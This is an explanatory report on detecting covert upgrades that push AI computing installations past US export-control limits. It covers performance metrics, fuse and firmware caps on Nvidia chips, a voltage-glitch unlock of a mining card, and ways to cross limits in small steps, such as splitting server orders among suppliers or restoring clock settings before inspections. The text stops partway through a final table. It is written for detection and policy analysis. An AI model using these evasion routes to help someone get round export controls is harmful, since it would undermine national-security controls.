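# Detecting covert upgrades of computing installations that sit just below export-control performance limits

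## What does it mean for a computing installation to sit just below a threshold?

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. Most trade needs no permission, but for certain items, destinations and uses the seller must first obtain an export licence, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules still apply once an item is abroad, where some re-exports from one foreign country to another and some transfers within a country also need a licence.

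The same computer can forecast the weather or help design a weapon, so US rules have long set limits by performance. The threshold is the level at which an export, transfer or use begins to need a licence, and a buyer who stays just under it acts lawfully. If that buyer later adds processors without declaring them, the result may be a system that would have needed a licence to buy. A covert upgrade is an undeclared change after delivery that takes a computing installation past a threshold. An installation here means the chips, servers, network and storage at one site, or at several sites that an operator runs as one. Whether anyone can detect the upgrade depends first on what the threshold measures.

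### Why performance

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, by Congressional Research Service analysts McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), lists the military uses that worried Congress: weapons design and testing, battlefield modelling, command and intelligence. It also shows that a computer's speed can be only loosely related to the danger it poses. Engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and a commercially available computer is enough to design one today. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes data and codes from real tests, which few countries have and those countries guard closely. A fast computer matters most to a state that has already tested, because it can then refine its weapons with fewer tests, or none, and hide its progress.

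A performance limit is thus a rough stand-in for military value. It is practical because a seller can work out a computer's peak speed from its design before shipping it, but cannot work out the buyer's intentions that way. The limit also has to serve two conflicting aims. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives them as keeping the most powerful systems from potential adversaries and letting US manufacturers compete where the risk is small. At that time, exporters needed a licence to send computers above a set performance level to tier 3 countries, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

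In the rule of November 2026 the concern has moved to artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies its new limit by the computing power needed to train or run advanced models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, following a presidential order.)

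### Limits on a machine

The controls of the 1990s applied to a complete computer. Their measure was composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An exporter took each processor's peak calculating rate and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of bits that the processor handles in one operation:

word-length factor = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

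A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of an operation. The exporter then added up the processors' performance, counting the fastest at its full value and reducing the others by an amount that depended on how they were connected.

A system that is just below a threshold one year can be far below it, or not worth controlling at all, a few years later. National-security controls began at 260 MTOPS until 1998, when the level rose to 2,000; by early 2006 it was 190,000. An Intel 386, a personal-computer chip of the 1980s, rated about 6 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000, which is well over the 1998 limit.

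In April 2006 a new measure took over, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) set out. Adjusted peak performance, in weighted teraflops (WT), counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For a computer with *n* processors:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a series of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The threshold changed from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT. A computer built from non-vector processors reaches the new threshold at a peak rate of 2.5 trillion operations per second, and one built from vector processors reaches it at about 0.83 trillion.

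The agency expected manufacturers to be producing a 4-gigahertz dual-core Itanium server processor, with a rating of 0.0384 WT, by the end of 2007. A computer with 19 of these chips would sit just below the threshold, at about 0.73 WT, and would need no licence on performance grounds. A twentieth chip would raise it to about 0.77 WT, above the threshold.

The switch also moved some computers from above the limit to below it, although the machines had not changed. Every computer at or below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was also below the new limit of 0.75 WT. BIS expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over the following six months.

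By then, export rules already covered upgrades. Exporters could send many computers under a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying case by case, but they could not use it for items they knew would raise a computer's performance above the limit for its destination. Applicants for a licence to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country had to file a security plan signed by the end user, and they had to do the same for parts meant to upgrade an existing installation there.

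The measure could not settle what counts as one computer. By the 1990s commercial users were commonly linking independent computers into clusters that worked on one problem in parallel. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe grids that go further, linking machines a great distance apart into a single unit. A limit on "a computer" is much clearer for one cabinet from one maker than for an equivalent system that the buyer can assemble from workstations, each far below the limit.

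### Limits on a chip

The controls that BIS released on 7 October 2022 went down to the component. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts, they covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The measure in use since 2023 is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

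The multiply-and-add step that dominates AI work counts as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices, the case that the rules count. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the H100 runs about twice as fast, but the multiplier is half as large, so its TPP is almost the same. The rules multiply by bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher merely because it handles shorter numbers faster. MTOPS partly adjusted for bit length, while weighted teraflops didn't count short operations at all.

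Performance density adds the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon made with the more advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100's area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. Under the 2023 criteria, a data-centre chip falls into the main controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A second class covers certain less powerful chips.

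A chip just under these limits differs from a computer just under 0.75 WT because the chip's circuits are fixed when it leaves the factory. A regulator therefore needs to know whether someone can unlock or add speed that the rating did not count. The chip limit also applies to each chip separately, so it permits a thousand chips that are each slightly below it, however much they can do together.

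### Limits on an installation

Two US limits do count what chips can do together, and they draw the boundary differently.

The older threshold comes from the definition of a supercomputer introduced with the October 2022 controls. In the text current on 11 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 772* defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit), or at least 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit), within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. (The November 2026 rule amends the same part of the regulations, which is why the date is given here.) A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. BIS uses a rack of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet as its example, and the volume limit equals 400 such racks on 6,400 square feet of floor. The volume may include empty space between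 racks and adjacent floors of the same building.

Nvidia lists the H100's peak 64-bit performance as about 67 trillion operations per second, so about 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops. With four eight-chip servers per rack, they would fill fewer than 50 racks, which fit well inside the volume. A "system" is any combination of equipment, parts and software that operates together to perform a function, so the chips must work together as well as meet the speed and volume criteria.

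The newer limit took effect on 19 November 2026, in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It depends on who receives the computing power and has no volume criterion. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled AI chips or servers anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, is the fullest account for non-specialists.

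Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips counted together, so the limit converts directly into hardware:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 758 chips the total is 11,994,592, below the limit by about a third of one chip. The 759th chip raises it to 12,010,416, above the limit. Since H100s commonly come eight to a server, in practice an installation would cross the limit when it goes from 94 servers to 95. The limit corresponds to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It applies to peak capacity rather than hours of use, so an idle chip reserved for a Chinese customer would count as much as a busy one.

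The threshold applies only to the computing power supplied to the covered companies. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to one Chinese firm is below the threshold, while a far smaller one that rents 800 to such a firm is above it. Judging how close an installation is to this limit therefore requires knowing which customers use its chips, as well as how many chips it has.

Whether an installation passes the limit can also depend on whether its customers are counted separately or together. In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and to computing power for "companies" in another. Suppose that two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each firm's total is 7,912,000, which is below the limit, but their combined total of 15,824,000 is above it.

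Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily lower the count, because the limit applies to a single data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose connections let them pool equipment, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as "a unified whole". A digital link can be enough. If an operator has two sites that each supply 400 H100s to the same Chinese customer, the sites supply 6,329,600 aggregate TPP each when run separately, or 12,659,200 together when run as one. Which figure applies depends on the network connections and the software that assigns the work, and distance does not appear to matter. An everyday internet connection between two buildings would hardly make them a unified whole, but a shared system that sends each job to whichever site has room looks much more like one. Some cases will fall in between,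 such as two sites that hold copies of the same data but schedule their work separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the mechanics of aggregation in particular.

### Upgrade, diversion and change of use

An installation that was lawful at delivery can come to need a licence in several ways. A covert upgrade adds capability through more chips, faster chips, or a new connection that turns two sites into one installation. Diversion moves controlled equipment to an unauthorised place or user. A change of use leaves the equipment in place and unaltered, but a new user or purpose brings it under a licence requirement.

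Added chips, diversion and a change of use leave different traces. If chips were added, a complete inventory shows more equipment at the site than the owner declared. After a diversion, the inventory comes up short or shows empty racks or substitutes, and the missing equipment is running somewhere else. After a change of use, the inventory matches the declaration, so an inspector who only counts and photographs servers will find nothing wrong. The evidence is instead in contracts, payments, user accounts, ownership records and network traffic.

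Southeast Asia offers a current example of how close these can be. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across the region, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. In these rentals, the chips stayed outside China and only their output went in. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips on. A missing chip would be evidence of such diversion but would not reveal the rentals.

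Renting was not clearly a breach in itself either. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes that BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and repeated this position in 2014. The new rule narrows that position and includes assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The position for the future is clearer. If a data centre starts supplying more than the limit to covered companies after its chips have arrived, the party making the transfer, which may be the owner or operator, needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

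A change of purpose can have the same effect, even if the customer stays the same. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s abroad for that work without triggering the requirement. If it began to train a general-purpose AI model on them, the exemption would no longer cover the use, even though the chips and the building were the same.

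Real cases can combine these events. Chips that disappear from one data centre and turn up in another are a diversion at the first site and may be a covert upgrade at the second, leaving a shortfall in one inventory and a surplus in the other. Linking two sites is an upgrade because the installation grows past the limit, but it is harder to classify from the evidence it leaves because both inventories stay correct. The evidence is in cables, network settings and records of where jobs ran.

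## Can a chip or server sold under the limit be made to exceed it?

Manufacturers often ship chips with some of the circuits switched off. A buyer who could switch them back on would have a chip faster than its rating. No one is publicly known to have done this to a data-centre chip that its maker had capped for export. In November 2026, however, reports described an engineer doing it to a cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the same silicon as one of Nvidia's export models. The restored chip would rate above the current US limit, based on its number of working units.

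### Why a weaker chip is often the same silicon

Large chips rarely come off the production line without defects, so manufacturers design in more copies of each circuit than the product needs. They test every chip, switch off the faulty copies (and often some good ones), and sell the chips to a common specification.

Nvidia's A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, uses a die (a single piece of silicon) called the GA100. The die has 128 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculating, and a standard A100 ships with 108 of them enabled. On some dies, nearly all of the other 20 also work. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* describes prototypes with 124 units enabled and 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the largest standard A100. At the same clock speed, a chip with 124 units can do about 15 per cent more work than a standard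 A100.

The same die can also go into a much weaker product. Nvidia launched the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, in September 2021. TechPowerUp's *CMP 170HX 10 GB* lists 4,480 working shading units (the small arithmetic circuits inside the multiprocessors) for the card, compared with 6,912 for an A100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance*, Nvidia probably made the cards from chips that had failed to qualify as A100s.

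A manufacturer that needs a weaker model for export can therefore start with a chip it already produces. How long the export model stays weaker depends on how the manufacturer capped its performance.

### The A800 and the H800

The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a chip only if it met two tests. The chip's processing figure, calculated much as TPP is now, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to "have or [be] programmable to have" a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, not counting traffic to ordinary working memory. The A100 met both tests. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices, which gives a processing figure of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second.

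Nvidia kept the processing power unchanged, reduced the speed of the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. With a slower link, the processors spend more time waiting for data.

An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Data Center Knowledge, *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*). That statement closely follows the wording of the rule. If customers could have restored the link speed with software, the A800 would have been a controlled chip from the start, regardless of its link speed on delivery.

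Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to reduce their link speed but not their processing power, according to *DeepSeek*, Allen's (2025) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Allen directs an AI policy centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected any new chip for China to take the usual several years to develop, and had assumed that Chinese customers would be left with the V100, a chip from 2017. Nvidia didn't need a new design because it already had a way to alter chips after manufacture.

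An early Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed*, contradicts this account. It relayed a claim from the Chinese site MyDrivers that the A800 ran at 70 per cent of the A100's speed. But eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reported a Chinese distributor's specification that shows the slower link on a chip that otherwise appears compatible with the A100. The 70 per cent figure may reflect the 67 per cent ratio between the two chips' link speeds.

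Nvidia then cut the H100's link speed in the same way and sold the result as the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* put the new speed at around 300 gigabytes per second and named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users. A better figure comes from engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who trained a leading model on 2,048 of the chips. Their paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports a cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and a reduction in 64-bit speed. The 64-bit reduction left the H800's processing figure equal to the H100's, because only the highest result across bit lengths counts.

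DeepSeek reduced the effect of the cap without altering its H800 chips. It scheduled the work so that a chip calculated on one batch of data while another batch was in transit, and it used extra network cards to carry traffic between servers. The chip-to-chip link stayed at 400 gigabytes per second. An inspector checking the chips for tampering would have found none, although the installation was doing work that the cap was supposed to hinder.

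Former officials told Allen that the administration understood by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 were defeating its policy, but sales continued until a new rule ended them in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year ending that month, though the total covers all its products.

### Fuses, firmware and drivers

A fuse on a chip is a switch that works once. The manufacturer blows it with an electric current, and the chip reads the pattern of blown and intact fuses at start-up to determine which circuits to enable. Software cannot restore a blown fuse. However, the disabled circuits usually remain on the die, so a physical attack that interferes with how the chip applies its fuse settings may re-enable them.

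An altered chip can keep its original label and model number, so a visual check may miss the change. A performance test is more useful, because a link speed or number of working units above the model's specification is strong evidence of tampering. The inspector would have to run the test with trusted software, since the owner controls the computer that reports the results.

Firmware is low-level code that runs on the chip. The manufacturer signs it with a secret key, and the chip runs it only if the signature is valid. The manufacturer can therefore change a firmware cap easily, but anyone else would have to steal the key, find a flaw in the check or attack the hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, says a dependable firmware limit needs three features: signature checking, rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version,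 and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has all three. Petrie proposes using them to disable a chip unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator, but acknowledges that without hardware changes the system would remain open to physical attack.

Altered firmware has a different digital fingerprint from the approved version, and a chip may be able to report that fingerprint through attestation. Physical tampering can also leave evidence if the manufacturer prepares for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends adding tamper-evident seals and accelerometers, which detect movement, to firmware controls. It presents the combination as an imperfect way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

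A driver is the program through which a computer's operating system controls the chip, and the owner can usually replace it. A cap only in the driver is the easiest of these to remove and the hardest to audit, since the owner can reinstall the official version before an inspection. Such a cap would also have been a poor way to comply with the 2022 rule, which counted a link at its higher speed if software could speed it up.

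### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's attempt to keep miners from buying up its gaming cards is the best-documented failure of a cap that relied on software. In early 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms 470.05 Driver Enabled Mining on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman, Bryan Del Rizzo, who said a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented the limiter's removal.

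About a month after the launch, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter. A driver for developers included internal testing code that lifted the restriction in some configurations, as Nvidia confirmed in a statement quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia withdrew the driver a day after releasing it, but copies were already circulating.

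Nvidia then revised the limiter and, from May 2021, extended it to most of that generation of cards. NiceHash, a mining software company, recovered 70 per cent of mining performance by August. In May 2022 it announced that it had recovered full performance on all but two of the limited models. The testing team at Benchmark.pl confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia restored the limiter through another driver, but only for owners who installed it. A later driver removed the limiter. A Reddit user wrote that their RTX 3080 Ti then mined twice as fast with ordinary software, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*.

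When the A800 appeared, HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used a lock similar to its mining limiter. Allen's account of the fuses makes that unlikely, and the two limits also had different purposes. The mining limiter had to leave the card at full speed for games, so the hardware had to stay fully capable while code detected mining. Nvidia could make the A800's limit permanent because it could slow the chip's link for every kind of work.

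### The closest public case

Permanent caps can fail too, as the CMP 170HX mining card shows. Nvidia sold it with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory, although the card contained far more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reports that in 2026 a software tool restored up to 64 gigabytes on some 8-gigabyte cards and up to 80 on some 10-gigabyte cards.

In November an engineer known as Kate went further with a physical attack on the chip. Leong (2026) reports in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* that nine of the ten cards Kate examined had 80 gigabytes of working memory and the other had 64. The unlocked cards can have between 120 and 126 working multiprocessors, more than the 108 in a standard A100. In early 16-bit tests they were about 18 per cent faster than an A100, but Amir (2026) cautions in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*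 that this comparison rests on a single benchmark.

The number of units gives a separate estimate. If each unit performs as it does in an A100, the TPP before and after is:

factory card: 4,992 × (4,480 ÷ 6,912) ≈ 3,240

restored card: 4,992 × (120 ÷ 108) ≈ 5,550, or about 5,820 with 126 units

The factory card is below the 4,800 threshold, while the restored card is above it. The factory card's performance density, about 3.9 on a die of 826 square millimetres, is also below the 5.92 that would put a chip with its processing performance in the main controlled class.

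Nvidia limited the card for commercial reasons more than a year before the October 2022 rule, so this was not the removal of an export cap. The reports also describe restored memory and processing units, whereas Nvidia reduced the A800's link speed. But the A800 is a modified A100 with the same GA100 die, so a similar attack on it is plausible.

The lack of a public case involving an A800 or H800 is only weak evidence that nobody has restored one, because a company that had done so would have every reason to keep quiet. But the incentive to try may have been modest. DeepSeek had shown that good engineering could make up for much of the lost link speed, and by early 2024, according to Allen's industry sources, large smuggling operations were supplying uncapped H100s. Leong adds that a mistake in the physical attack can permanently disable the card. That risk is much greater for an operator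 with thousands of expensive chips than for a hobbyist with a cheap card.

Resale prices may give outsiders a clue that a chip can be upgraded. An early report on the software tool, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, described the CMP 170HX as a $250 card. Digital Citizen then reported prices above $1,000, and by 12 November Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* put the price at $2,500. A similar price jump for a capped export model would suggest that buyers had found a way to use more of it, though a general shortage could have the same effect.

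### Changes to the board and the server

An owner can also change the parts around the chip rather than the chip's own limits. Many such changes make a system more useful without affecting its TPP.

| Change | TPP | Useful performance |
|---|---|---|
| More or faster memory | Unchanged | Larger models fit; answers often come faster |
| Faster link between chips | Unchanged | Training across many chips speeds up |
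| Higher power limit, same top clock speed | Unchanged | The chip can hold its top speed for longer |
| Higher top clock speed | Rises in proportion | Rises if memory and cooling can keep up |
| Disabled processing units restored | Rises in proportion | Usually rises |
| Stronger chip modules installed | Rises to the new chips' total | Rises |

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank IFP, explains that Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced type. This memory makes the H200 better at inference, the running of a finished model, because memory speed usually limits inference more than processing power does.

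Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits, and IFP rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful. Yet Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated before mass production that the H20 would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference with large language models. A chip with a low TPP can therefore perform well on some of the work that the controls are meant to restrict.

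Owners can also add memory after purchase. By 2025, workshops in China were rebuilding Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to carry 48 gigabytes instead of the original 24. The change leaves its TPP at about 5,285. Adding memory to a data-centre chip is harder because the memory stacks are in the same package as the processor, not mounted separately on the board. But Chinese repair shops do replace high-bandwidth memory on A100 and H100 boards. Notebookcheck reports that they charge 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per card (about $1,400 to $2,800) for work ranging from resoldering to memory replacement. These repairs do not take a chip past its original specification, but they show that the skills exist. An inspector can detect extra memory by opening the machine or running a test program, though the extra memory would not breach a limit based on TPP.

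If the owner of a chip with a TPP of 4,700 raised its top clock speed by a little over 2 per cent, the chip would pass the 4,800 threshold. An inspector working from model numbers would still record 4,700, because the 2022 rule bases the rating on the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Measuring the clock speed under load would detect the increase, unless the owner had restored the normal settings for the visit.

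Replacing the modules in a server has a much larger effect. AI servers commonly hold eight chips on removable modules, and by IFP's figures, replacing eight H20s with eight H200s would give the server almost six times the processing power. The owner would first have to obtain the H200s, so an unlicensed swap would probably involve chips diverted from elsewhere. The server and chip counts would still match the declaration, so an inspector would have to identify the individual modules to find the upgrade.

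## How can a whole installation pass a limit through small, permitted steps?

In November 1998 a US Defense Department study described how a buyer could raise a computer above the licence limit without altering any chips. The buyer would declare a system rated below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors that each rated below 2,000 MTOPS. Nobody had to notify the government of the additions. A congressional committee investigating China's acquisition of US technology later reported the study's warning.

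### Why the 1998 rule missed the additions

At that time, civilian buyers in tier 3 countries could obtain a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Above that level, the exporter needed one (GAO, *Export Controls*, 1998). Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, a new law required the exporter to notify the Commerce Department, and officials then had ten days to object. Below 2,000 MTOPS, the exporter did not have to give notice.

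Suppose that a processor rates 1,000 MTOPS on its own, and that each extra processor adds 750 to the total, because the MTOPS formula discounted processors after the first:

8 processors: 1,000 + (7 × 750) = 6,250 MTOPS

10 processors: 1,000 + (9 × 750) = 7,750 MTOPS

16 processors: 1,000 + (15 × 750) = 12,250 MTOPS

The exporter files a notice for the eight-processor computer, and officials raise no objection. Six months later the buyer orders a board with two more processors. The board alone rates 1,750 MTOPS, so the seller has nothing to report. Once the buyer installs it, the computer rates 7,750 MTOPS, and buying it in that form would have required a licence. Three more such boards would raise the rating to 12,250 MTOPS.

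Every document in this sequence is accurate. The upgrade goes unnoticed because the notice requirement applied to each shipment separately, and nobody was responsible for assessing a new shipment together with what the buyer already owned.

By 2006, exporters could not use a licence exception for parts they knew were for upgrades. This was only a partial safeguard, because a dealer who sells two boards to a new customer may not know what computer they are for. The Defense Department study identified a similar weakness in the original notices. A foreign buyer could appoint a US company to file the notice, and that company might know nothing about the computer's real use.

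### Machines designed to grow

The upgrade in the 1998 warning was easy because manufacturers had designed their computers for it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, defines scalability as the ability to increase a system's power in increments by adding processors, memory or connections. Scalability includes both how far the largest version exceeds the smallest and how easily an owner can move from one to the other.

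Symmetric multiprocessors, in which several processors share one memory and one operating system, were the easiest to enlarge. The owner switched the machine off, inserted new processor boards and restarted it. Most programs could use the extra processors without changes. One model, the Cray CS6400, held up to 64 processors and accepted new ones while running.

Buyers who started with a small configuration paid about the same per processor as those who bought a large one. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics priced its PowerChallenge at $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18, or about $64,000 and $67,000 per processor. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to high performance in such machines was financial rather than technical.

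Companies that were unsure about parallel computing often bought fewer than 16 processors at first, to limit their initial investment while keeping room to expand. A small purchase followed by additions was therefore normal commercial behaviour, and in a seller's records it would have looked the same as the first stages of a covert upgrade.

Massively parallel computers, in which each processor has its own memory, could grow much further, by a factor of a hundred or more. But owners usually needed the manufacturer's engineers to install a large configuration, and often had to rewrite their software to use it well. Manufacturers relied on these field engineers as their "eyes and ears", and lost that source of information when an owner could do the upgrade alone. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident that they knew where nearly all their multiprocessor cabinets were, but could not know how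 many processors each one contained.

For these machines, the rating at sale is a poorer guide to the eventual risk than the user-attainable performance, which is the level an owner can reach without the manufacturer's help. Goodman and colleagues classed the most expandable multiprocessors as "uncontrollable", also taking into account features such as small size and sale through dealers. They estimated that effective control was impossible below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected this threshold to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

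The government relied on this study when it relaxed the controls in 1996. By the study's own forecast, the 7,000 MTOPS limit would be out of date within about two years, so the weakness the Defense Department warned of in 1998 was already foreseeable. However, a second GAO report, *Export Controls* (1998), found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The engineering argument shows that owners could easily enlarge their machines, but not how many did.

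In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which the government released after the 1995 work, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that hardware controls were still viable, although much weaker than before. Very large machines remained the best candidates for control. In 1995 these cost more than $10 million each, numbered in the tens at most, and still needed the manufacturer's specialists.

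### Clusters of ordinary computers

An owner could also connect many small computers instead of using an expandable machine. In April 1998 Los Alamos National Laboratory built a cluster called Avalon in four days for $150,000, using 70 Alpha processors and other ordinary personal-computer parts. Avalon was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, but only about 540 MTOPS per processor.

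According to Goodman and colleagues, a network is only as controllable as its most controllable part. A cluster of workstations may have no part that officials can control. The network hardware was on general sale, and the software that divided the work among the workstations was free on the internet. The MTOPS formula did not provide a way to rate a network of separate computers.

Clusters were weaker than their combined speed suggests. The networks between workstations were typically ten to a hundred times worse, in both bandwidth and delay, than the connections inside a purpose-built parallel machine. This greatly hindered weather prediction, where the processors must keep exchanging data, but had little effect on image analysis, where each computer can work on its own piece and the results are combined at the end. Experts from industry and government who met in October 1997 thought that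 writing software to exploit a large network fully would take several years, by which time the best computers would be about ten times faster.

A well-tuned program could reach 80 to 90 per cent of the theoretical peak speed of a Cray vector computer, but even on purpose-built parallel machines, programs typically reached 10 to 20 per cent. At those rates, a parallel machine needed at least four times the Cray's peak speed to do the same work. An upgrade could therefore take an installation past a threshold while adding much less useful capacity than the rating implied.

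### The ninety-fifth server

Today's AI installations are clusters by design, and the limit of November 2026 adds up the TPP of their chips with no discount for the connections. Take a data centre that rents all its capacity to Chinese companies and uses servers with eight H100s each:

94 servers: 94 × 8 × 15,824 = 11,899,648 TPP

95 servers: 95 × 8 × 15,824 = 12,026,240 TPP

One server adds 126,592 TPP, or about 1 per cent of the limit. The last step over the limit therefore looks like any routine expansion, leaving a purchase order, shipping papers, a new set of network addresses and a small rise in power use.

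Unlike the 1998 notice requirement, the new rule applies to the total at the data centre, so the 95th server needs a licence even though the shipment is small. If the seller of the first server knew that the operator planned to supply more than the limit to Chinese companies, that sale would need one too.

The weak point is now that each supplier may not know what the others have sold. Suppose one supplier sells the operator 40 servers, another 35 and a third 20. Their shipments come to about 5.1 million, 4.4 million and 2.5 million TPP, each less than half the limit, but together they make the 95-server installation. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. A supplier that asks only about its own servers would still miss the total, and asking about the whole site helps only if the operator answers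 truthfully.

Other controls block this route in many places. Under the same rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips in any quantity to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company that meets certain conditions. Data centres owned by Chinese companies are also covered wherever they are. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that exports to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau have needed a licence since November 2023. The 12-million limit therefore matters most for a non-Chinese operator, in a country such as Japan, that rents chips to Chinese customers.

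### Other ways past the limit

An operator can reach the same limit without adding another server of the same kind. The table compares adding the ninety-fifth server with four other ways to reach the limit.

| Route | Physical change | Main records | Performance as the limit counts it | Usable performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | One more server, with cables and power | Purchase, shipping and network records | Rises by 126,592 TPP per H100 server | Rises slightly |
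| Replace old chips | New chips in the same racks | Purchase of new chips and disposal of old ones | Rises if the new chips have a higher TPP | Usually rises |
| Link two sites | Cables and switches, or only new software | Network contracts, settings and job logs | Two totals become one | Rises for work that the sites can share |
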